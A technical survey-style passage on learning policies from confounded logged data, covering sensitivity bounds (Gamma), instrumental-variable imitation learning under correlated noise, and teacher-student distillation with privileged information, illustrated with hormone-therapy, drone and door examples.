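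The case study uses hormone therapy after menopause, where confounding once misled doctors on a large scale. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomized trial, the therapy raised the rate of heart disease so much that the researchers stopped that arm early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

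Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, representing relief from menopausal symptoms. With a bonus of 0.93, two standard methods that ignore confounding did worse than treating nobody. The robust method also did worse than treating nobody at Γ = 1.05, by 0.24 points, but did better at Γ = 1.20, by 0.47 points.

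That benefit held only in a narrow range of Γ. The policy went from harmful to beneficial between 1.13 and 1.15, and the benefit was gone by 1.28. At 1.35 the policy was slightly worse than treating nobody, by 0.08 points, and at 2.1 it treated nobody. With larger bonuses, when nearly everyone should get the therapy, the robust method was sometimes so cautious that it did worse than a standard method. The study shows that a robust method can avoid a known error, but someone without the trial data could not have known which value of Γ worked best.

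### When decisions follow one another

Over many steps, a small hidden influence can add up. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin flip, U, decides whether the patient recovers. At each of T steps, the clinician leans slightly toward action 1 if U = 1 and toward action 0 if U = 0:

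P(action 1 | U = 1) = √Γ / (1 + √Γ)

P(action 1 | U = 0) = 1 / (1 + √Γ)

At Γ = 2, these probabilities are 59% and 41%. Among patients who got action 1 at every step, the odds of recovery are Γ^(T/2) to 1, so 59% recover after one step, 85% after five, and 97% after ten. Among patients who got action 0 at all ten steps, only 3% recover. A learner would conclude that always choosing action 1 cures nearly everyone, but the true recovery rate is 50% under any policy.

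Bounds that allow for a persistent hidden cause have to be wider, because the factor by which hidden facts may distort the record multiplies at each step. They widen even more if there is no limit on that distortion. If clinicians choose action 1 in 40% of cases at each step, only about one patient in 10,000 gets it ten times in a row, so the log contains almost no evidence about the policy of always choosing it. To get useful bounds, researchers restrict how the hidden cause behaves over time.

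Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden facts affect only one decision, at a known time. In their example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the first doctor may decide on antibiotics partly because of an unrecorded illness, while the intensive-care team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation with up to five steps, the researchers set the confounding of the first decision to Γ = 5. Using their bounds, they could still conclude that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides every return by Γ, could rank the policies only up to Γ = 1.75.

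A second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, compared a plan that adds a speech-generating device for slow responders with one that uses the device throughout. In one version the first plan was worse, but standard evaluation ranked it higher at a true Γ of 2. The new bounds showed that confounding could account for its whole apparent advantage. In both simulations the researchers knew which decision was confounded, which a hospital usually can't verify. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions makes the optimization problem much harder.

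These values of Γ are not directly comparable with those in the worked example. Namkoong and colleagues follow an older model, by Paul Rosenbaum, in which Γ limits the difference between two patients with the same record, whereas in Tan's model it limits the difference between one patient and the average. Two patients who each differ from the average by a factor of 2, in opposite directions, differ from each other by a factor of 4.

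Another option is to allow confounding at every step but assume that the hidden cause has no memory. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, assume that each step brings a new hidden cause, which depends at most on the current recorded state. The learner can then work backward from the last step, as in ordinary planning, and compute a worst-case value for each action:

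Q(s, a) = α × (average of Y) + (1 − α) × (average of Y in the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of cases)

where α = P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s))/Γ, and Y is the immediate reward plus the worst-case value of the next state. For action 1 at Γ = 2, α is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. The worst third of cases contains all the failures and a few successes, for an average of 0.10. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.52, as before. Because both averages come from ordinary regression, the method also works with large sets of continuous measurements. With two actions the bounds are as tight as possible. With more than two they remain valid but may be wider than necessary.

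Under this assumption, ranges widen more slowly. If ten decisions like the one in the example did not affect each other, always choosing action 1 would bring between 5.2 and 7.9 successes. The total range is ten times as wide as for one decision, but the range per decision is the same. The total range can widen faster if actions also affect later states, because the worst case at one step then leads to a worse starting point for the next.

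The assumption that hidden causes don't carry over from one step to the next is strong, since frailty or poverty doesn't change from hour to hour, but the log can provide some evidence against it. If the assumption holds, the next recorded state should depend only on the current state and action, so a patient's earlier history shouldn't improve the prediction. If the history does improve it, something persistent is probably missing from the record.

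*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds a policy's long-run average reward in processes that continue indefinitely. It assumes that a new policy would not change how common each value of the hidden cause is within each recorded state. Wind that changes at random meets this condition. Kallus and Zhou say that fixed traits such as socioeconomic status do too, but a trait that affects how patients progress may violate it, because a new policy could change which patients end up in the critical state. In their simplest test, a random walk between two states, the true average was 1.5, and the bounds included it at Γ = 3, the actual strength of the confounding. The exact calculation is practical only for small problems.

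### Using traces of the hidden cause

A persistent hidden cause makes bounds wide, but some recorded variables, called proxies, reflect it. With two suitable proxies, the learner can sometimes calculate the policy's exact value instead of a range.

Suppose half of all patients are frail, which doctors notice but don't record. A drug cures 40% of frail patients and 80% of the rest, so giving it to everyone would cure 60%. Doctors give it to three quarters of the frail patients and a quarter of the others, so it cures only 50% of the patients who get it. The chart also contains a nurse's note and a lab result, each of which is bad for 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. The note and the lab result are related to each other and to the doctors' choices only through frailty.

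| Patients | Bad lab result | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Got the drug, bad note | 75.4% | 43.1% |
| Got the drug, good note | 45.7% | 62.9% |
| All patients | 50% | ? |

Between the first two rows, the share of bad lab results falls by 29.7 points and recovery rises by 19.8 points, or two thirds of a point for each point drop in bad results. Both changes reflect the same difference in frailty. The share of bad results is 4.3 points higher among all patients than in the second row, so recovery should be about 2.9 points lower, at 60%. The learner reached this correct answer without knowing who was frail or how accurate the lab test was.

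The calculation fails if the note is unrelated to frailty, because the first two rows would be the same. It also fails if frailty has three levels that matter and the lab result has only two values, because there are more unknowns than equations. A note that barely reflects frailty magnifies sampling error, because the learner has to divide by a very small difference.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply this idea to sequences, using past and present observations as the proxies. They prove that the expected reward of a new policy is identifiable if certain matrices of probabilities are invertible, a condition that generalizes those above. They note that this fails when the hidden cause is drawn independently at each step, because past observations then carry no information about it. The method therefore needs the hidden cause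 to persist across steps, whereas Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that it does not.

The test is a simulated nine-hour stay in intensive care, with four recorded health states, three levels of treatment and a hidden risk level, low or high, that never changes. The corrected learner's average return was about 1.4% higher than that of a learner that ignored the confounding. This is weak support for the theorem, which requires as many recorded values as there are combinations of recorded state and hidden risk. The simulation has four recorded values and eight combinations. The method also corrects only the rewards and uses the logged transitions unchanged, even though the hidden risk affects both.

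### Choosing Γ

An analyst cannot determine the true value of Γ from the log, because it depends on what the log leaves out. Analysts usually compare the hidden facts with recorded ones, removing one recorded variable at a time to see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a study where smoking changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A doctor who doubts that any hidden fact matters more than twice as much might then choose Γ = 3.

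In the hormone therapy data, removing a variable usually multiplied the odds by between 0.8 and 1.2, which corresponds to Γ of up to 1.25. Age and a few other variables had larger effects. Kallus and Zhou also suggest testing how a policy trained with one value of Γ would perform if the true value were different. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker.

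But the most important fact may be missing because it is hard to record, like a patient's appearance or the tone of a conversation. In the blood-pressure example, blood pressure alone decided the treatment, so the odds of treatment A were infinite or zero, and no finite Γ is large enough. Removing variables from a chart that omits blood pressure would not reveal this.

The comparison can also understate the influence of a recorded variable. If an analyst removes age but leaves in retirement status and a list of chronic illnesses, the odds change little because those variables still carry much of the information about age. A hidden fact that is not closely related to any recorded variable would have a larger effect. Hidden facts can also combine, so two that each change the odds by a factor of 1.5 could together change them by a factor of about 2.25.

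The bounds can also be needlessly wide, because Γ measures only how strongly hidden facts affected the choice. If doctors choose between two drugs mainly by habit, and their habits have nothing to do with how patients would respond, the habits cause no bias but could still imply a very large Γ and therefore wide bounds.

Reporting the value of Γ at which the conclusion would change is often easier than choosing Γ in advance. In the example, that value is 4/3. A clinician can't easily say what Γ is, but may well know whether something missing from the chart could have moved the chance of treatment from 40% to 47%. If it could have, the log alone doesn't justify always choosing action 1.

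### Keeping the old policy or running an experiment

The log gives the value of the clinicians' own policy without any assumption about hidden facts. In the example, that policy succeeded in 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 64% of cases. Always choosing action 1 is guaranteed to do at least as well only if Γ is at most 4/3. At Γ = 2, switching to it could raise the success rate by up to 15 percentage points or lower it by up to 12.

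Keeping the old policy means leaving the decisions to the clinicians, because a learner can't reproduce their decisions. A clone that chose action 1 for a random 40% of patients would succeed between 50% and 72% of the time at Γ = 2. For the same reason, the baseline in Kallus and Zhou's algorithm has to be a rule based on recorded facts, such as treating nobody. A policy that beats that rule in the worst case won't necessarily beat the clinicians, so a hospital should also compare the policy's lower limit with its own success rate.

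If the lower limit is above the current rate for every plausible Γ, the hospital can switch. If the upper limit is below it, the hospital has no reason to switch. Otherwise, only an experiment can settle the matter without further assumptions, and it need not be large. If the true success rates are 70% and 60%, a randomized trial with about 350 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A million more logged decisions would not narrow the range. Kallus and Zhou's 2020 paper recommends using such bounds to guide data collection or a trial, not to replace them. Where a trial would be unethical or too slow, the cautious choice is to keep the clinicians' policy and start recording the reasons for their decisions.

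Bounds from the log can also shorten an experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage approach in which a learner first extracts what it can from confounded logs and then experiments. At Γ = 2, for example, action 0 can't succeed more than 68% of the time, so a trial could drop it once action 1 has clearly passed that rate. Since 2025, Bareinboim's group has extended this work to deep reinforcement learning, training a policy for the worst environment that fits the log, and to reward shaping. In reward shaping, an upper limit on each state's value serves as the function Φ from the first section and steers the learner toward states that might still be good. A mistaken limit does less damage there than in a trial that drops an action, because shaping doesn't change which policy is best. A learner that keeps exploring can still find that policy, but it will take longer.

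## Using past states as instruments when noise is correlated over time

Bounds like those in the previous section are wide because they allow hidden facts to influence decisions in almost any way. A learner that knows more about how the hidden cause works can narrow them. If the cause is noise that adds to the recorded action and fades after a few steps, the learner can often recover exactly what the demonstrator meant to do.

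Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, give the example of a pilot trying to fly a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. The record shows the drone's positions and movements, but not the wind or the pilot's intentions. A learner that copies the recorded movements also copies some of the wind's effect on them.

### How the wind gets into the clone

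Let s(t) be the drone's distance to the right of the line, in meters, and a(t) its sideways movement in the next step. The pilot always tries to correct half the deviation. Each gust g pushes the drone once, and then again by the same amount one step later:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + g(t) + g(t−1)

The gusts are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The gust g(t−1) helped bring the drone to its present position and is still pushing it, so a drone to the right of the line is probably still being blown to the right.

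To see how much this matters, substitute the second equation into the first, which gives s(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) + g(t) + g(t−1). The covariance of s(t) with g(t−1) is 1, so the long-run variance V of the position satisfies V = 0.25V + 3, and V = 4. Cloning by linear regression then finds a slope of

−0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25

When the drone is 4 meters to the right, the pilot steers 2 meters left and the old gust pushes the drone 1 meter right on average, so the recorded movement averages 1 meter left. The clone therefore learns to correct only a quarter of each deviation.

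If the clone flies in the same wind, its position has a variance of 8, twice the pilot's. A second learner trained on the clone's flights would find a slope of −0.125, because each round of cloning halves the correction in this kind of wind.

The error carries over to the reward. Suppose the pilot minimizes the sum of q s² + r a² over time, where a is the intended correction, and plans as if there were no wind. The best rule is then to correct a fixed share K of the deviation, with

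q/r = K² / (1 − K)

The pilot's K of 0.5 gives a q/r of 1/2, while the clone's K of 0.25 would give 1/12. A learner that relied on the recorded movements would therefore infer that the pilot cares only one-sixth as much about staying on the line, relative to effort, as he or she really does.

### The previous position as an instrument

Economists often deal with hidden causes by finding an instrument. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses airline tickets as an example. In the holiday season both prices and sales rise, so a naive learner may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. Fuel cost can serve as an instrument because it changes ticket prices but has no effect on how many people want to fly. Comparing sales when fuel was expensive with sales when it was cheap therefore shows how customers respond to price.

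Swamy and colleagues use the drone's previous position, s(t−1), in the same way. It has to meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the noise in the current action. The drone reached s(t−1) before either g(t−1) or g(t) began.
- It affects the current action only through the current position. This would fail if the pilot remembered the previous position and used it to judge how fast the drone was drifting.
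- It is related to the current position. A drone that was far to the right a moment ago is probably still to the right.

The first two conditions imply that, whatever the previous position was, the noise in the current action averages zero. The pilot's policy π must therefore satisfy

E[ a(t) − π(s(t)) | s(t−1) ] = 0

This is called a conditional moment restriction. Consider all the times when the drone was 4 meters to the right one step earlier. It is now 3 meters to the right on average, and its average recorded movement is 1.5 meters to the left, or half a meter for each meter of deviation. Using all the data, the slope is

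E[s(t−1) a(t)] / E[s(t−1) s(t)] = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

This is the pilot's actual rule, and it restores the ratio q/r to 1/2. The learner has estimated E[a | do(s)], the average action if someone placed the drone at s, whereas cloning estimates E[a | s].

### DoubIL and ResiduIL

Few real tasks are linear, so Swamy and colleagues developed two algorithms that can train neural networks to satisfy the moment equation. DoubIL needs a simulator and imitates twice:

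1. Clone the recorded actions in the usual way. The resulting policy is biased, but it reproduces how the drone moved in the wind.
2. For each recorded state s(t−1), use this policy and the simulator to generate a new state for time t.
3. Train a second policy to predict the recorded action a(t) from the simulated states.

The simulated states have the right distribution given s(t−1), but they contain new gusts instead of the one that also affected a(t).

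The third step has to compare averages. The paper's pseudocode instead fits each recorded action to a single simulated state. In the drone example, this would give a slope of −0.28, because much of the variation in the simulated position is unrelated to the recorded action. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues averaged the policy's output over several simulated states, using independent sets of draws to keep the gradient unbiased. Averaging this way gives a slope of −0.5 in the drone example.

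ResiduIL needs no simulator. It is a game between the policy π and an adversary f, which tries to predict the policy's errors from the previous state:

min_π max_f E[ 2(a(t) − π(s(t))) f(s(t−1)) − f(s(t−1))² ]

The algorithm computes this score on recorded transitions, adjusts the policy to lower it and the adversary to raise it, and repeats. The adversary's best choice is the average error given the previous state, which makes the score the mean square of that average. The score is then zero only when the moment equation holds. With the clone's slope of −0.25, each meter of previous deviation would predict an error of −0.19 meters, while with a slope of −0.5 the previous deviation would not predict the error at all.

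Swamy and colleagues prove that over T steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, the imitation gap is at most

c κ ε T²

Here ε is the remaining error in the moment equation, and c depends on the noise (it is 1/2 for a standard normal distribution). The ill-posedness κ is the largest possible ratio between a policy's real error and the part of that error that the instrument reveals. If the learner considers only linear rules in the drone example, κ is 1 divided by the correlation between the previous and current positions, or 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33. The bound assumes that the learner faces the same kind of noise as the demonstrator.

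The experiments used three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft and controlling two running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers added both new random noise and the noise from the previous step to each action. Both algorithms recovered the demonstrator's intended actions more accurately than cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the demonstrator's performance on the two robots. These results show that the algorithms can solve the equation when the noise has exactly the form that the theory assumes, but the experiments didn't test how often real noise has that form.

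### Comparing the clone with the corrected policy

The difference between the cloned policy and the instrumented one equals the average noise at each state. In the drone example it is −0.25s − (−0.5s) = 0.25s, the push left over from the old gust. Swamy and colleagues suggest using this difference to test for correlated noise. If the two policies still differ greatly when there is plenty of data, the record probably contains correlated noise, which biases the cloned policy most in the states where the two differ most.

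Agreement between the policies is less informative. If the wind blew steadily during each flight but varied in strength between flights, the drone would settle where the pilot's correction canceled the wind, and the recorded movement would be zero at every position. Cloning and the instrument would both give a slope of 0, and a learner that used this slope would let the wind carry the drone away.

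### Privileged information and noise together

DoubIL and ResiduIL assume that the demonstrator decides from the recorded state alone. Shao and colleagues designed the DML-IL algorithm for cases like the airline fares in the first section, where the record omits both the staff's knowledge of the season, u, and the noise from operating costs, e. They assume that e(t) is independent of e(t−k) and call k the noise horizon.

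The learner's policy uses the whole history h(t) to infer the season. For training, the instrument is the older history h(t−k), which ends k steps earlier:

E[ a(t) − π_h(h(t)) | h(t−k) ] = 0

The target π_h is the demonstrator's policy averaged over the possible values of u, given the history. The equation holds because the residual consists of the error in guessing u and noise that is independent of the older history, both of which average to zero.

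DML-IL first trains a rollout model that takes a history up to t−k and generates the missing k steps. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, which don't share the noise in the recorded action. The printed algorithm computes its error from one generated history at a time, so an implementation needs the same averaging as DoubIL.

The imitation gap is at most T²(c ε ν + 2δ). The factor ν plays the same role as κ and never decreases as k increases. The term δ measures how much of the privileged information can't be inferred from the history, and more data does not reduce it.

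Shao and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated demonstrations of 500 steps each, with k from 1 to 20. In ticket pricing, ordinary cloning and cloning from histories both earned little more than a random policy. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the season, so it earned clearly less than DML-IL. DML-IL's advantage shrank as k grew, and at k = 20 the two methods did about equally well, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand.

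DML-IL also did best on Ant, HalfCheetah and a third robot, Hopper. In these tasks, the demonstrator knew a changing target speed that the record left out. The researchers had rescaled the recorded positions so that a learner could infer this speed from the robot's past movements. Many real records would contain no such clue.

### How long the noise lasts

The instrument must be a past state from far enough back to be uncorrelated with the noise. Suppose each gust pushed the drone for three steps instead of two. The previous position would then be correlated with the noise, and using it as the instrument would give a slope of −0.34, which is better than the clone's −0.16 but still wrong. Using the position two steps back would give the correct slope of −0.5.

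Using a state from further back than necessary is valid in principle, but it makes a weaker instrument. With the original two-step gusts, each additional step back halves the instrument's correlation with the current position, so the learner needs four times as much data for the same precision. Using the position from ten steps back would require about 260,000 times as much data as using the previous position.

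Shao and colleagues tested values of k that were too small when the true horizon was 10. In the table, a reward of 1 matches a demonstrator without noise, and a reward of 0 matches a random policy.

| Assumed k | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On HalfCheetah, the method still worked with a moderate error in k but failed abruptly when the error was larger. In ticket pricing, it got steadily worse as the error grew, so engineers can't assume a small error in k is harmless.

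Shao and colleagues state that data generally can't verify k, so k has to come from knowledge of the task. But Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, propose a way to choose the instrument from data. Their method tries past states one at a time, starting with the most recent. For each state, it finds a policy whose errors average zero given that state, then tests whether the errors are fully independent of that state. It uses the first state that passes as the instrument. With enough demonstrations, the method picked the right state more than 80% of the time in three simulated tasks.

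But they also prove that if all relationships are linear and all noise is normal, every candidate passes. The drone example meets both conditions, so with three-step gusts the test would accept the previous position, and the learner would settle on −0.34. Learning the horizon from the data therefore requires further assumptions about the noise or the dynamics.

### Noise that doesn't simply add

The other main assumption is that the noise is added to the intended action, which is plausible for wind or for costs added to a price. Tagor and colleagues describe a trade-off in which instrument methods don't need a causal diagram but need stronger assumptions about the form of the confounding. If the noise can combine with the intention in any way, the demonstrator's policy is generally not identifiable, and the learner can again only compute bounds.

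Medicine often violates this assumption. Swamy and colleagues list intensive care as a possible application, with the doctor's intention to treat as the intended action and an unrecorded condition such as fever as the noise. But a fever might lead staff to treat patients whom the doctor would have left untreated, while changing nothing for patients the doctor already meant to treat. Its effect would then depend on the doctor's intention, so the two couldn't simply be added. Shao and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit every setting, "especially in the healthcare domain where non-linear confounding is typical." A hospital should consider this warning before using past states as instruments, even if the method works well on simulated robots.

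### Causal confusion is usually a different problem

A learner can also rely on the wrong features even when nothing is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained to imitate the driver learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking.

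They reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the learner's inputs in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in actual play. They called the previous state and action a confounder. To fix the problem, they trained policies for many subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by running the policies or by asking the demonstrator about selected states.

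Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. The learner in these experiments sees the previous state and action, so neither can be a hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation and a sufficiently flexible model, cloning would find the right policy. They blame covariate shift, a difference between the situations the learner meets when it acts and those in its training data. For example, a car that has learned to continue whatever it was doing will keep braking after it brakes once by mistake, which the demonstrator never did.

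The evidence mostly supports Spencer and colleagues. They repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable performance with better optimization and different models. Some of de Haan and colleagues' own learners also caught up with the demonstrator when given many more demonstrations, although others never did. Spencer and colleagues agree that a cause that really is hidden, as in the drone example, would do harm even with unlimited data.

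Remedies for one of these problems don't solve the other. Spencer and colleagues propose giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the situations the learner will meet. Reweighting wouldn't help the drone, because the average recorded movement is −0.25s at every position, regardless of how the positions are weighted. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes another common remedy, used for driving, that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the learner can't simply continue its previous motion. Deleting past positions from the record entirely would also delete the instrument needed to remove the effect of the wind.

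## Training a student from a teacher with privileged information

In robotics, designers often build the demonstrator themselves. They use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy, called the teacher, that sees the exact position of every object. The student, a second policy that will run on the real robot and sees only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) explain in *To Distill or Decide?* that this approach separates learning to act from learning to see, which is usually faster than learning both at once from images.

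The designer of a teacher-student system can read the hidden facts during training and change what the teacher knows, neither of which is possible with drone footage of human drivers. But a student that only copies a better-informed teacher still has the problem described in the earlier sections.

### What the student learns

Let s be the full state, which the teacher sees, and o what the student sees, including any memory of earlier images. If π_T is the teacher's policy, the usual training loss in state s is −Σ_a π_T(a | s) log π(a | o). Many states can produce the same o, and the average loss over those states is

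−Σ_a E[π_T(a | s) | o] log π(a | o)

This is smallest when

π(a | o) = E[π_T(a | s) | o]

So the student mixes the teacher's actions across states that look the same to it, like the clone in the blood-pressure example. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this policy averaging. Robots with continuous controls often learn by minimizing squared error instead, so the student outputs the average of the teacher's actions. If the teacher swerves a meter left or right equally often around an obstacle that the student can't see, the student learns to drive straight into it.

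The average depends on which states appear in training. In behavior cloning, these states come from the teacher's own runs. In DAgger, a common alternative, the student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The student learns to recover from its own mistakes, which reduces the covariate shift described in the previous section, but it still averages over states it can't tell apart.

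Imitating such a teacher can make the student perform much worse than it could, even when the task is simple. In one example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. Suppose the corridor extends 10 cells each way and the student sees one cell ahead. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher sees the goal and goes left half the time and right half the time, so a student that imitates it steps left or right at random until it sees an end, and needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

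### A teacher that never looks

Weihs and colleagues also describe a choice between doors. With four doors, the first always gives a reward of 1. One of the other three, chosen at random, gives 2, and the remaining two give -2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so when it imitates the teacher it opens each of the three risky doors a third of the time.

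Now add an option that the original example lacks, which is to pay 0.2 to look behind the doors before choosing.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 |
| Student that looks, then opens the best door | 1.8 |
| Student that always opens the first door | 1 |
| Student that copies the teacher | −0.67 |

The teacher has no reason to look, so the clone never looks either, although looking is the best thing it could do.

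Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve this. As with the blood-pressure record, a softmax reward fitted to what the student sees favors the wrong actions, here the three risky doors. A learner that accounts for the teacher's knowledge avoids this mistake, but it still can't infer the penalty for looking, because the teacher would skip looking at any positive penalty. The student needs to know the penalty, since looking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 1.

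### Combining imitation with rewards

Designers often let the student practice with rewards after it has copied the teacher. Weihs and colleagues show that this can work worse than skipping the copying. In their version of the example, the first door opens only with a long code, which is the same every time. A student that has learned to open risky doors must unlearn that habit before it can find the code by chance.

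Their method, ADVISOR, decides in each state how much to imitate. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measures how far this policy is from the teacher, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D between their action probabilities. The student's loss is

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−αD)

where α is a constant that the designer sets. If the auxiliary policy can reproduce the teacher's action, D is close to zero and the student imitates. At the doors, the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's choice a probability of only one third, so D = ln 3. With α = 4, imitation gets a weight of about 1%, and the student learns almost entirely from rewards.

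In the test with the code, imitation averaged −0.59, reinforcement learning 0, and the best ordinary combination of the two −0.17. ADVISOR averaged 1, so it must have learned the code. In a more realistic test, where an agent searched simulated homes for a type of object, ADVISOR mainly made learning faster. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone. By the end, reinforcement learning was slightly ahead, at 31.6% to 29.9%, while pure imitation reached only 13.6%.

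ADVISOR needs a reward signal and a student that can practice. Its weighting can also keep the student from learning to collect information in advance. Suppose the student can only look behind the doors from a booth on the way to them. The teacher always walks past the booth, and the auxiliary policy can copy that perfectly, so w is 1 and the student learns to walk past too. It can then learn to take the sure 1 at the doors, but not to earn 1.8.

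Walsman and colleagues' *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (2023) deals with teachers whose performance no student can match. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the method estimates how much reward the clone would get from each state, then uses these estimates to guide a new student's exploration. This could steer the new student toward the booth, because a clone that has looked can follow the teacher and earn 2, while one that hasn't averages −0.67. But it works only if the clone's training included states in which it had already looked. The designer also has to train a second student from scratch.

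The designer can instead give the privileged information to a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action and isn't needed after training. If the critic's input includes which door has the reward, it scores a risky door at 2 in a third of cases and −2 in the rest. The student averages these scores to −0.67, which is the door's true value to someone who can't see behind it, so this method avoids the harm caused by averaging the teacher's actions.

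In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), students that copied a better-informed expert learned faster at first but leveled off at lower performance than students trained with a privileged critic. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses a privileged critic to train robots that have to move in order to see. This critic uses both the true state and the student's history, because the student's next actions, and therefore its future reward, depend on what it has already seen.

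### Changing the teacher

If the designer can retrain the teacher, the teacher can learn to give advice the student can use. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, point out that an ordinary expert "does not know what the trainee cannot see" and may therefore encourage unsafe actions. Their algorithm, A2D, repeatedly lets the student act, trains it to imitate the teacher in the states it reached, and updates the teacher to increase the student's reward. In the door example, a teacher that always opens the winning door would score −0.67 by this measure, so it should learn to demonstrate looking. Warrington and colleagues report better results than with a fixed expert or direct reinforcement learning. The method can't help when the teacher is a person or a fixed planning program.

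SITT, a later method, trains both policies together and subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward when the student can't match the teacher's actions. In the door example, the mismatch is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the teacher prefers looking only if the penalty is more than about 0.18 per unit of mismatch. But a large penalty can make the teacher avoid useful actions because they are hard to copy.

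Mammadov and colleagues instead prevent the teacher from using facts that the student can't see. They introduced the approach in the alignment paper in May 2026 and developed it further in *RAIL* (2026). A policy has no imitation gap if, once the student's observation is known, nothing else the teacher sees affects its action. RAIL tries to bring this about as follows:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator, which records what both the teacher and the student would see at each moment.
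2. Two neural networks, called encoders, turn the two views into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when the views come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments. This favors information that both views contain.
3. With the encoders frozen, reinforcement learning trains a single policy on the teacher's encoded view.
4. The first three steps repeat. After training, the student runs the same policy on its own encoded view.

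Freezing the encoders is essential, because otherwise reinforcement learning would push the teacher's private information back into them to earn more reward.

The researchers tested RAIL on four simulated tasks. In Corners, only the teacher sees which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles all around it, but the student sees only the three cells in front and has to turn to see more. In CollectHealth, the student searches for boxes whose positions only the teacher knows, and the score is the share of boxes collected. In QuarterCheetah, which simulates a running robot, the student sees only half of each image. The table shows the student's results.

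| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

On the two grid tasks, students did worse with an ordinary privileged teacher than with no teacher. RAIL outperformed plain reinforcement learning only on the two tasks with images. When reinforcement learning could change the encoders, the student's success in Corners fell to 28%. With the encoders frozen, a separate network predicting the target corner from the teacher's encoded view was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among four corners.

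RAIL needs matching pairs of teacher and student views, which are easy to get from a simulator but rarely exist for human demonstrators. The researchers also don't prove that the policy uses only shared information. The test in Corners is good evidence for that task, but a designer would have to repeat it for the private information in any new task.

Designers can also choose by hand what the teacher may know. In Meher, He and colleagues' *Racing the Clock* (2026), a robot searches simulated homes for as many objects of one type as it can find within a limited number of steps. One expert knew where every object was. The other knew which types of room tend to contain the object, but not what was in rooms it hadn't entered. The less informed expert found fewer objects, but the student trained on it found more. With 2,000 steps, the fully informed expert found 100% of the objects and its student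 65.5%, while the less informed expert found 98.0% and its student 72.7%. With 150 steps, the experts found 91.3% and 45.7%, and the less informed expert's student still did slightly better, at 31.6% to 28.3%.

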